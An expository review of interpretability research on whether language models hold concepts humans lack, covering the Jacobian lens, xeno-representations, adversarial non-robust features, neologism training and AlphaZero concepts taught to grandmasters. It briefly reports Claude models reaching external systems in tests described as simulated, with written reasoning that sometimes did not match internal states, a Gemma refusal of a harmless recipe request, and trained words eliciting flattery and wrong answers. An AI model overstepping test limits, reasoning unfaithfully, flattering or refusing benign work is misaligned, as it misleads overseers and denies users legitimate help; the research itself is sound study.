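*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) measures how much of an activation disposes the model to produce particular words. Its Jacobian lens finds one direction in each layer for every token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along a token's direction makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later.

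To find these directions, they measure how a small change in a layer's activation h affects the final layer, and average the result over positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

The directions come from multiplying J by the matrix that converts final activations into token scores. Averaging picks out a general readiness to output a word rather than its use in one text. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" in several layers.

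The J-space is the set of activations that a small number of lens directions, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together. In each layer, it explained at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain. After excluding latents that mainly trigger the next word, the researchers also found that at most about 15% of a sparse autoencoder's latents lined up closely with a few lens directions.

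The other 85–90% also includes features that people can understand. The latents outside the J-space include one for the loop variable in code that counts down, one for the first digit of a page range in a citation, and one for section headings in academic papers. Gurnee and colleagues write that such features encode "no nameable concept", but their labels describe them clearly. The model also used a familiar grammatical concept, the past tense, without being disposed to name it. A sentence in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

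A direction in the J-space may also fail to match a human concept. The lens finds the word an activation tends to produce, but it doesn't show which inputs activate the feature. A direction named "limit" could be active on inputs that don't involve limits, or inactive on some that do, just as the latents for "b" didn't exactly match the letter.

The J-space is also more important than its small share of variance suggests. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to choose an item from a category, such as sports, then edited its activations to swap in a different item. They split each concept's direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part carried only 6–7% of the direction's variance, but editing along it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they heavily suppressed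 the J-space, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that needed several silent steps of reasoning but barely declined on simple classification.

This helps explain how texts can recover 60–80% of the variance when the J-space holds less than 10%. The J-space figure is based on only a simple sum of about 25 single-token directions. A natural language autoencoder can use hundreds of words in sentences, and a whole network converts them back into an activation. A text can mention a section heading or the past tense even when no lens direction for those words is active.

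The lens has other gaps. A concept like "prompt injection" appears only as two separate tokens, and some readouts make no sense to the researchers, who can't tell whether these reflect noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, finds strong evidence for some kind of working memory but treats the lens as a rough approximation to it. It expects the lens to produce some false positives and to miss concepts such as twenty-two in models that store each digit as a separate token. How well the method works may also depend on the model. *J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt to replicate the results on a much older and smaller model.

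### The estimates side by side

These figures have different denominators, so they can't be averaged, and a high one doesn't contradict a low one.

| Estimate | Source | What it counted | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | Huang and colleagues | GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8 | Whether the rest had bad descriptions, several meanings or no human concept |
| 25% | Zaigrajew and colleagues | Image-network units for which a newly written label beat the starting list | Whether the new label names a concept that the list truly lacked |
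| 5% | Zhang and colleagues | Pairs of autoencoder and letter in which one latent closely matched the letter | Whether the model itself lacks the concept, or how other concepts would fare |
| 26% | Zhang and colleagues | Random latents with a short rule that held on new tokens | Whether the rest would make sense in ordinary text |
| 96% | Lad and colleagues | Well-predicted V1 and V4 neurons for which a description yielded at least one strongly exciting picture | Whether the description covers everything that excites the neuron, or works in a live animal |
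| 60–80% | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Variance in Claude activations that a second network rebuilt from text | How much the text truly describes, or whether words could express the remainder |
| Under 10% | Gurnee and colleagues | Activation variance explained by a few single-token directions, beyond chance | How much of the activation people could understand |
| Up to 15% | Gurnee and colleagues | Autoencoder latents closely aligned with a few such directions | Whether the other latents lack a plain description |

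## Judging the claim that some features have no human counterpart

A latent that matches no human concept may be a mixture, a product of the autoencoder's settings, or something nobody has described yet. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) go further in *Xeno-Interpretability*, arguing that large language models may use distinctions for which people have "no adequate concept". They call these xeno-representations.

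The claim that some features have no human counterpart differs from three more familiar ideas about alien AI. A system could be far more capable than people, have goals that people don't share, or propose research that nobody would have thought of. In all three cases, people might still understand the abilities, goals or research after an explanation. New combinations of familiar concepts don't count as xeno-representations (features with no human counterpart) either. A mermaid is fictional, but anyone who knows what people and fish are can understand the idea. By the same reasoning, the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 don't qualify, because one sentence in familiar terms describes them.

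Pierucci and colleagues use M for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The xeno-representations are the remainder:

X = M \ H

Defining X doesn't show that it contains anything. Its size also depends on what counts as "adequate", which has no precise definition here. X is much smaller if a page of mathematics counts as adequate than if only everyday concepts do. The claim is most radical for the fourth of the grades distinguished at the start, concepts that people could not learn from any description or any number of examples.

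The question matters for safety because evaluators test models for behaviour they can already name, such as deception or power seeking. If a model's actions depended on a distinction that none of these terms covers, the tests could miss it.

### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues support their claim by comparing the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. At any point in its processing, a network has an internal state, which consists of its activations. Any set of states counts as a property, whether it is "the states in which the refusal direction exceeds a threshold" or an arbitrary selection. The argument has four steps:

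1. A description is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet, so one can put all possible descriptions in a single numbered list.
2. If activations can take any real value, there are infinitely many states.
3. By Cantor's theorem, an infinite set of states has more subsets than any numbered list can contain.
4. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

The standard proof of the third step pairs each description on the list with a different state. It then defines a property that includes each of these states exactly when the paired description excludes it. This property differs from every description on the list for at least one state.

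The mathematics is sound, but it would apply equally to a thermometer. If temperature can take any real value, some sets of temperatures have no finite description, and this doesn't mean that thermometers use alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most properties are not meaningful in a model. They count something as a representation only if it tracks a regularity across contexts and takes part in the model's computation. They say it is an empirical question whether any representation lies outside human concepts.

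The argument also can't apply to any unit in a real network. Suppose a unit reads 1,000 activations and fires when w · h + b is positive. Its 1,000 weights and one constant, stored at 16 bits each, take up about two kilobytes and specify exactly the states in which the unit fires. Every unit in a trained network has a finite description like this, so none can be among the properties that Cantor's theorem shows to be indescribable.

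A list of weights doesn't show what the unit detects, so it is more relevant to ask how long a useful description would have to be. Pierucci and colleagues also consider length when they turn to real networks, which store activations with limited precision and so have a finite number of states. With N states there are 2^N properties, and a long enough list of states can describe any of them. A layer of 1,000 activations at 16 bits each has up to 2^16,000 states. Specifying an arbitrary set of them would typically take about 2^16,000 bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

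Almost all possible properties are that complicated, but the unit's property can be specified in only two kilobytes. Any property a network computes is a rare exception, because the file that stores the network also specifies the property. Counting the possible properties therefore doesn't show whether the shortest explanation of a unit in human terms takes a few words or hundreds of pages.

Pierucci and colleagues also cite theorems that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, whether or not people can interpret them. These theorems have the same limitation, because they show what a network could represent and not what training produces.

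### Methods that look for human concepts

The argument about how researchers search is stronger. Probes need labelled examples, concept activation vectors need a concept chosen by the user, and Network Dissection needs a list of concepts. Even when a method starts from the network, as sparse autoencoders do, researchers often judge the results by whether they can label them. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that published findings are a biased sample. Familiar concepts may dominate the findings because the methods were designed to find them.

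Suppose a model has 1,000 features. Researchers probe for 50 human concepts and find 45 of them, each in a different feature. They would get the same result whether all of the other 955 features had human counterparts or none did. A long record of successful probes therefore provides almost no evidence about how many features lack a human counterpart.

This also means the bias is not evidence that X contains anything. Choosing features at random and reporting failures as well as successes would give better evidence. Zhang and colleagues did this with autoencoder latents, but only in a spelling exercise, so many of the failures probably have ordinary explanations.

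### Three criteria for a candidate

Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for internal structures that meet three criteria:

1. Researchers can find the structure repeatedly across a defined set of contexts.
2. Changing it affects the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods describe it only weakly or inconsistently, although the structure itself is stable.

As a control, researchers should compare the effect of changing the structure with the effect of changing random directions by the same amount. They should also use one set of data to choose the candidate and predict its effect, and another to test the prediction, because a search through many structures and outcomes will find some striking coincidences.

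The third criterion is the weak one because it depends on the describing method as well as on the feature. A poor captioning model would produce many candidates, and so would polysemantic units, whose descriptions change with the examples someone sees. The modular-addition unit might have met all three criteria until someone found its cosine formula. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later be given an ordinary interpretation, and they don't want to declare anything permanently unknowable. Meeting the criteria would therefore show that a feature is important and unexplained, but not that people cannot understand it.

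The criteria are a research programme, and Pierucci and colleagues don't report a feature that meets them. Their examples are hypothetical. The "syntactic braid" would track a joint relation between clause depth, token position, punctuation and sequence length. The "echoid" would make distant tokens more likely to share a spelling feature, but they admit that people could describe the echoid completely. They also imagine moving a model's activations from "love" towards "Gödel's second incompleteness theorem". Any two activation vectors have a halfway point between them, but they note that it matters only if the model uses it.

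Pierucci and colleagues discuss one real case, in which Claude models reached external computer systems during security tests that the instructions described as simulated. Anthropic found weak evidence that the models' written reasoning sometimes didn't match their internal states. Pierucci and colleagues use this case to show that readable reasoning can be incomplete, and say explicitly that it isn't evidence of a xeno-representation.

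### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The strongest experimental evidence for features that people don't share comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make an image classifier mislabel them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the alterations often change patterns that help to classify images, whereas many researchers had treated the errors as flaws in the networks.

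"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst allowed alteration to every image. Suppose dogs are labelled +1 and cats −1, and a feature averages +0.2 for dogs and −0.2 for cats. If invisible alterations can shift the feature by 0.5 in either direction, an adversary can move the averages to −0.3 for dogs and +0.3 for cats, so the feature is useful but non-robust.

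To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which the labels looked wrong:

1. They trained a classifier on ordinary photographs.
2. They chose a wrong class for each training image and altered the image slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class.
3. They gave the image the wrong class as its new label. For example, a photograph that still looked like a dog might now have the label "frog".
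4. They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

In one version, they chose the wrong class at random. In another, they used a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a "frog" and every cat a "dog". The fixed rule makes the test harder, because a network that learned what dogs visibly look like would call ordinary dogs "frogs". A network could do well only by learning from the invisible alterations.

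| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. A network that relied only on the visible content under the fixed rule would score close to zero. The 43.7% score therefore suggests that the alterations contained information that also applied to new photographs.

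Networks with other architectures could also learn from the fixed-rule images. The architectures that learned the most were the easiest to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network, which suggests that different networks learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that explanations can't be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people while models depend on such features.

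### Objections to the experiment

The altered images may have contained faint traces of robust features. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on only ten robust features of the altered images. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the classifier scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so robust features explain some of the original result. When the wrong classes followed the fixed rule, it scored only 6.8%, below chance. The fixed-rule result is therefore the better evidence, even though its accuracy is lower.

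In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from unaltered images with wrong labels. He trained a network briefly, had it label its training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these images with the first network's wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. He concluded that the first network's errors had passed on some of what it had learned to the second.

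Ilyas and colleagues suggest in their reply how this might happen. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and the new network can then learn the same association. People can see a green background, so learning from wrong labels doesn't by itself prove that a network uses invisible features. However, this explanation works less well for the fixed-rule images, where the visible content consistently points to the wrong class.

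In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) created image alterations that fooled one network but not others. They fooled the original network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time, while ordinary alterations fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on images with Nakkiran's alterations classified 2.5% of ordinary images correctly. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit flaws in a single network and contain nothing useful for classification.

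Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, since they had claimed only that some adversarial examples involve useful features. They also pointed out that it counts against Wallace's explanation, because the original network's predictions agreed with the labels in both cases, but the new network learned to classify ordinary images in only one.

When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with ordinary alterations, the effect was smaller. With one limit on the size of the alterations, the new network gave the correct class for 23.7% of images and the class suggested by the visible content for 40.4%. With another kind of limit, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. The network did learn something from the invisible patterns, but how much depended on the type of alteration.

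### Later results

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues reproduced the original result and tried to separate the two kinds of adversarial example. They checked whether an alteration made for one network also changed the predictions of four others trained from different starting weights. Very small alterations often exploited flaws in one network, while larger ones mostly changed features the networks shared.

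After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time, but examples designed to fool only one network returned to the correct label 86% of the time. The shared patterns are therefore less fragile than the term "non-robust" suggests.

The features also seem to occur outside everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the version of the experiment with random wrong classes on five sets of medical images. The new networks scored 59% on a tissue-image task, where guessing would score 11%, and 82% on a pneumonia task, where guessing would score 50%. Because the wrong classes were random, some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh found.

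Mouton and colleagues also trained networks to resist adversarial attacks, which makes them rely mainly on robust features. These networks scored 2 to 12 percentage points lower than standard networks on ordinary test images, but higher on most of the datasets when the images had noise, blur or similar changes. On the tissue task, they scored 46% on changed images, compared with 25% for the standard network. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can cause mistakes even on unaltered photographs, and identifies ordinary test images on which robust networks outperform standard ones.

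Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether these features describe anything important about the images. They trained networks on datasets containing only robust or only non-robust features, using methods that need no labels, such as having the network fill in missing parts of an image. They then measured how well a simple classifier performed using what each network had learned, relative to one using a network trained the same way on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative score across the training methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones.

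Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They extracted the features from classifiers trained with labels, which might have put other training methods at a disadvantage. But the robust features also came from such classifiers and transferred well, so this can't fully explain why non-robust features transferred less well. If non-robust features reflected deep regularities that people had missed, we would expect them to be more useful across training methods.

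### Invisible features and indescribable ones

The mislabelling experiment shows that networks can use patterns people don't notice. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns incomprehensible to people, but their experiment didn't test whether anyone could describe them. People may be able to understand these patterns without noticing them, just as they understand infrared light without seeing it.

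*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may fail to recognise non-robust features because their eyesight isn't sharp enough or because they can't grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. Only the second explanation would support the claim that people lack the concept, since an instrument could help with weak eyesight. The article also describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels that computers would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance for most of the images, so people can recognise at least some of what misleads a network.

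Superposition could explain why the alterations look like noise even if every feature involved is familiar. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that an adversary slightly activates many unrelated features whose directions overlap with the target's. Suppose an alteration activates 100 features by 0.1 each, and each overlaps with the "cat" direction by 0.05. Together they add 100 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5, to "cat". The alteration would look like noise because it combines 100 different features, each only weakly present. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from such images because the combined features are themselves useful.

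In toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units, more superposition generally made attacks easier, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, sparse autoencoders rebuilt the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which is consistent with less superposition. But nobody can yet measure or control superposition directly in a real network, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

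Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). They adjusted random noise until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed a particular class, such as "cat". The resulting images varied along about 3,060 dimensions, out of a possible 3,072 for CIFAR-10 images, while natural photographs of a class varied along only about 10 to 20. The network's "cat" region therefore fills so much of the space of possible images that a small change can move almost any image into it.

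This is a huge mismatch between the images that a network and a person would call a cat, but it doesn't show that the network has a richer concept of cats. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP with a meaningless string of letters in place of a description. The region of images that CLIP matched to the string had about as many dimensions as the region it matched to "a photo of a bedroom". The size of these regions probably reflects how little training controls a network's response to images unlike any it has seen.

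All of this evidence concerns images, where changes to pixels can be too small for people to notice. Pierucci and colleagues make their claim about language models, which process words that people can read, so even a clear result about images would support their claim only indirectly.

### Reasons to expect familiar concepts

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and later training rewards responses that people prefer, so human categories are among the most useful patterns for them to learn. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and expect a large overlap, but they argue that models may also develop intermediate distinctions that need not match human ones. The latents for "the letter near the start" may be a modest example, since they only partly match the human concept of a first letter, although they are still easy to describe approximately.

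Human text may have less influence when models learn from one another. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that had learned human language drifted away from it once training rewarded only success at a shared task. In other experiments, agents invented codes that worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. But a code can be hard to read even when it refers to ordinary things, so these results don't show that the agents had new concepts.

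Another reason to expect familiar concepts is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that different models converge on the same representation of the world. If the structure of the world determines which concepts are useful, people and models might arrive at many of the same ones. According to Pierucci and colleagues, later work by Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for model size and found much weaker evidence of overall convergence, though models still tended to agree about which items are close neighbours.

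However, adversarial examples often fool several independently trained networks without fooling a person, so networks can converge on features that people don't use. The similarity between InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors and neurons in mice is more encouraging, because it connects an artificial network with a brain. Even so, people needed careful experiments to recognise those features, and having similar neurons doesn't give anyone the concept.

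The most direct evidence against the strong claim is that some features seemed mysterious until someone described them. The neuron that adds "John" and the modular-addition unit both look arbitrary until the right description makes them simple to understand. People may also be able to learn a concept that has no name from examples, as when researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

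These successes are a biased sample too, because researchers are more likely to publish a feature they managed to explain than one they gave up on. A fairer test would choose important, unexplained features at random, before anyone knew which would be easy to explain, and report how many remained unexplained after a fixed amount of work. Repeating the test with more varied inputs and better models to write the descriptions would show whether the unexplained share keeps shrinking. If some features remained unexplained after every attempt while their effects stayed stable, they would be much stronger candidates for xeno-representations than any yet reported.

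## Naming and learning a concept that has no word

People learn many words from examples, without a definition. They might learn a model's undescribed concept the same way, and a new word would let them refer to the concept while they work out what it means. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that interpretability needs such words, which they call neologisms.

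### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. Even when a concept seems shared, they expect careful inspection to reveal differences that a familiar label makes easy to overlook. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, whose activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They would call its concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably isn't quite what people mean by sentiment.

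They also think new words would encourage a useful level of detail. No language has a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, because nobody would need it twice, and a word as broad as "thing" conveys very little. A good name for a machine concept would fall between a full account of the network's calculations and a summary of its behaviour.

Hewitt and colleagues agree that any concept may have a description in ordinary language, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one. They defend new words as more convenient. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat the description every time, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse".

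This is a good argument for new words, but it doesn't support the strong claim in the title. If a long description exists, people can understand the concept with their existing vocabulary, only more slowly. A name also wouldn't help with a concept that people could never learn. Hewitt and colleagues say that a successful neologism has to refer to something just beyond what the learner already understands.

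Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap, because people don't yet know how to do what such systems do. That doesn't always follow, since a system can also beat people by applying familiar concepts faster. Hewitt and colleagues respond better to those who would rather map every circuit in a network, pointing out that biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone didn't explain how the worm works.

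Only one of Hewitt and colleagues' first experiments tried to learn a concept from a model. Gemma rated several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word to favour the answers Gemma rated highest. When they used the word to request "extremely" good answers, Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they requested "extremely not" good ones. Gemma refused one request for an extremely not good tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. Refusals were often among its lowest-rated answers, but people could have found this pattern by reading those answers, without the new word.

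### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea more thoroughly on a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Their method has five steps:

1. **Add a token.** The new word, such as "~short", gets its own embedding, which starts as a copy of the embedding of a neutral word.
2. **Collect examples.** The researchers add "Give me a ~short answer" to ordinary questions. They pair each question with an answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't. For each word, they used 2,100 examples based on 700 questions.
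3. **Train the embedding.** Everything else in the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.
4. **Ask what the word means.** The model lists synonyms or describes the answers that the word calls for.
5. **Plug the answer in.** The researchers replace the new word in the prompt with the model's own synonym or description and check whether the behaviour returns.

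The training compares each answer's probability with its probability at the start. For an answer y, let r(y) be the log of its current probability minus the log of its starting probability. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, who tried the method on the model Mistral 7B, use a loss equivalent to

−log σ(β[r(y₁) − r(y₀)]) − log σ(βr(y₁))

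where y₁ shows the concept, y₀ doesn't, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how much the differences count. The first term falls as the word favours y₁ over y₀. The second falls only if y₁ itself becomes more likely, so the training can't succeed just by making y₀ rarer. With β = 0.2, the loss starts at 1.39 and drops to 0.44 once r is 5 for y₁ and −5 for y₀.

The results below show how far each prompt moved Gemma from its usual behaviour (0%) to that of the training answers (100%).

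| Concept | New word | Gemma's long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The new words averaged 92% and the long descriptions 83%. Gemma's own accounts worked impressively well, given that it had never been given a description of any of these words. For the word trained on wrong answers, for example, it wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

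The long descriptions were partly the work of a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemma answered twelve questions about each new word, and Gemini condensed the answers into one instruction. Most of the questions also asked Gemma to answer in the style of the word. If Gemma flattered the user in its answers, Gemini could have inferred from the tone that the word meant flattery, whatever Gemma wrote about the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the word for frequent use of "like".

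A description can also reproduce the score without matching the concept. The training data for wrong answers came from asking for answers that were factually wrong or fatally flawed. Gemini's summary instead specified random words, strings of characters and incomplete sentences. A judge would rate gibberish as wrong, which may be why this description scored 127%, but someone relying on it would not expect a fluent, false answer. The plug-in test has the same weakness as testing only whether drawn pictures activate a unit, because it doesn't check that the description and the word apply to the same things.

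All seven concepts also had names before the experiment began, which made it possible to check the results. But the table doesn't show whether the method could reveal an unknown concept. When a concept has a name, a new word may not be the best way to ask for it. In Park and colleagues' test, a new word and a plain instruction shortened answers about equally, to 53 and 55 words. For answers suited to children, the plain instruction closed 86% of the gap and the new word 69%.

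Hewitt and colleagues also tested a concept with no obvious description: answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it assigns to a reference answer. After training, 67% of Gemma's answers met this standard, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The word gave people some control over this property, but the test didn't require anyone to say what the more probable answers had in common.

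Combining new words, one of their main promised advantages, proved harder than using them one at a time. Requests that joined two new words scored 52% on average when the words were trained on a single phrasing, and 76% when they were trained on more varied phrasings. Park and colleagues trained their words separately, and asking for both words at once reduced the score for child-friendly answers from 69% to 23%.

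### The case of "lack"

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes an early experiment in which researchers trained a word on single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma made up an Ancient Greek origin for the word, saying it meant "not" or "without", and listed "no", "lack", "absence", "void" and similar words. The researchers at first thought "lack" was a failure.

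Hewitt and colleagues added "Give me a lack answer" to a range of questions, and the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe consisted of little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never encountered the trained embedding, cutting the median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they have similar effects on models, though people see no connection between them.

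On the scale in the table, "lack" closed 65% of the gap. Among the other words that Gemma offered for single-sentence answers, "statement" closed 86% of it, "text" 60%, "citation" 14% and "record" none. So an odd request for a "[noun] answer" doesn't always shorten the reply. But "text" worked almost as well as "lack", though it has no clearer connection with brevity than "record" does. Testing a few hundred random nouns would show how unusual the effect of "lack" is.

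The name "machine-only" also depends on which words the researchers find odd. A person asked for a "lack answer" might leave things out too. The transfer to Gemini may have occurred because both models come from Google and learned the association from similar training data.

"Lack" may be most useful for exposing a gap in the researchers' own label. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that "lack" produces a clipped tone that an explicit request for a single-sentence answer doesn't. The training answers were terse as well as short, and the new word came to stand for both properties. English already has the word "terse", so the model revealed a property that people had overlooked rather than one they had no concept for.

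Some of the other strange synonyms probably come from the starting embeddings. The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". None of these five closed more than 5% of the gap. Training the same word from several starting embeddings would show which synonyms come from the examples.

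Mistral went further and invented words. When Park and colleagues asked it about their new word for child-friendly answers, it sometimes wrote "Mutexpoitary" or "Poornessily", and explained the latter as making things simple for everyone. They suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word itself, which had rarely appeared in answers. If so, a strange word in a model's explanation may be a misspelling and still have an ordinary meaning.

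### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) took nearly the opposite approach in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They studied AlphaZero, a chess program that became superhuman by playing against itself. They looked for concepts that nobody had specified in advance and taught them without naming them.

Before each move, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones from the same tree and recorded one layer's activations after each move. They then looked for a direction v that separates the two:

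v · z⁺ > v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ is the layer's activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ its activations along a worse one. If AlphaZero is avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality runs the other way. Among the directions that fit, they chose the one with the smallest ‖v‖₁, which favours directions that use few of the layer's activations.

Suppose three activations are (5, 2, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 2, 4) in a worse one. A direction that uses only the first number scores the preferred line higher, because 5 is more than 2. So does a direction that uses only the third number, with a negative weight. Adding worse continuations that branch off at later moves rules out many directions that fit by accident.

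Schut and colleagues took the starting positions from AlphaZero's own games. They chose positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones AlphaZero learned late. They then filtered the candidates in two ways.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. It was trained on some of these positions and tested on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Students trained on a concept's examples improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

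The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild v from k directions that summarised the activations in AlphaZero's games, then from k directions that summarised those in grandmasters' games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

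"Novel" here means that a concept matches AlphaZero's games better than it matches a sample of human games. An idea that players know but rarely get to use could therefore count as novel. The filter is still better than asking whether a concept has a name because, as Schut and colleagues point out, any description in words will make a new idea resemble old ones.

Work on a different chess network also suggests the later layers are a sensible place to look. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. Familiar concepts are therefore harder to detect in the deeper layers, but the result doesn't show what, if anything, has replaced them.

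### Teaching the grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Nobody told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle illustrated.

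| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One of the concepts shows how hard they are to put into words. In its first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, which allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. That sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn had not advanced. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared a pawn sacrifice close to White's own king.

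The grandmaster called the second idea useful but "not natural", and went from solving none of the four puzzles for this concept to solving two of four new ones. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting tactical weaknesses for long-term and defensive purposes, but acknowledge that it isn't obvious exactly what the examples have in common.

### Did they learn the concepts?

The sample is very small. Across 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these rises and falls imply an error of at least about 0.3. The average gain would still be clearly above zero with an error of 0.3, but a cruder test that counts only rises and falls is less convincing. If the two were equally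 likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5.5% of the time.

The study also had no control group, since all four grandmasters received the teaching. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, so they could not deliberately choose easier ones for the second, but with so few puzzles the tests could still have differed meaningfully in difficulty by chance. They acknowledge that the teaching may have primed the grandmasters to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, although they think players this strong are less susceptible to this.

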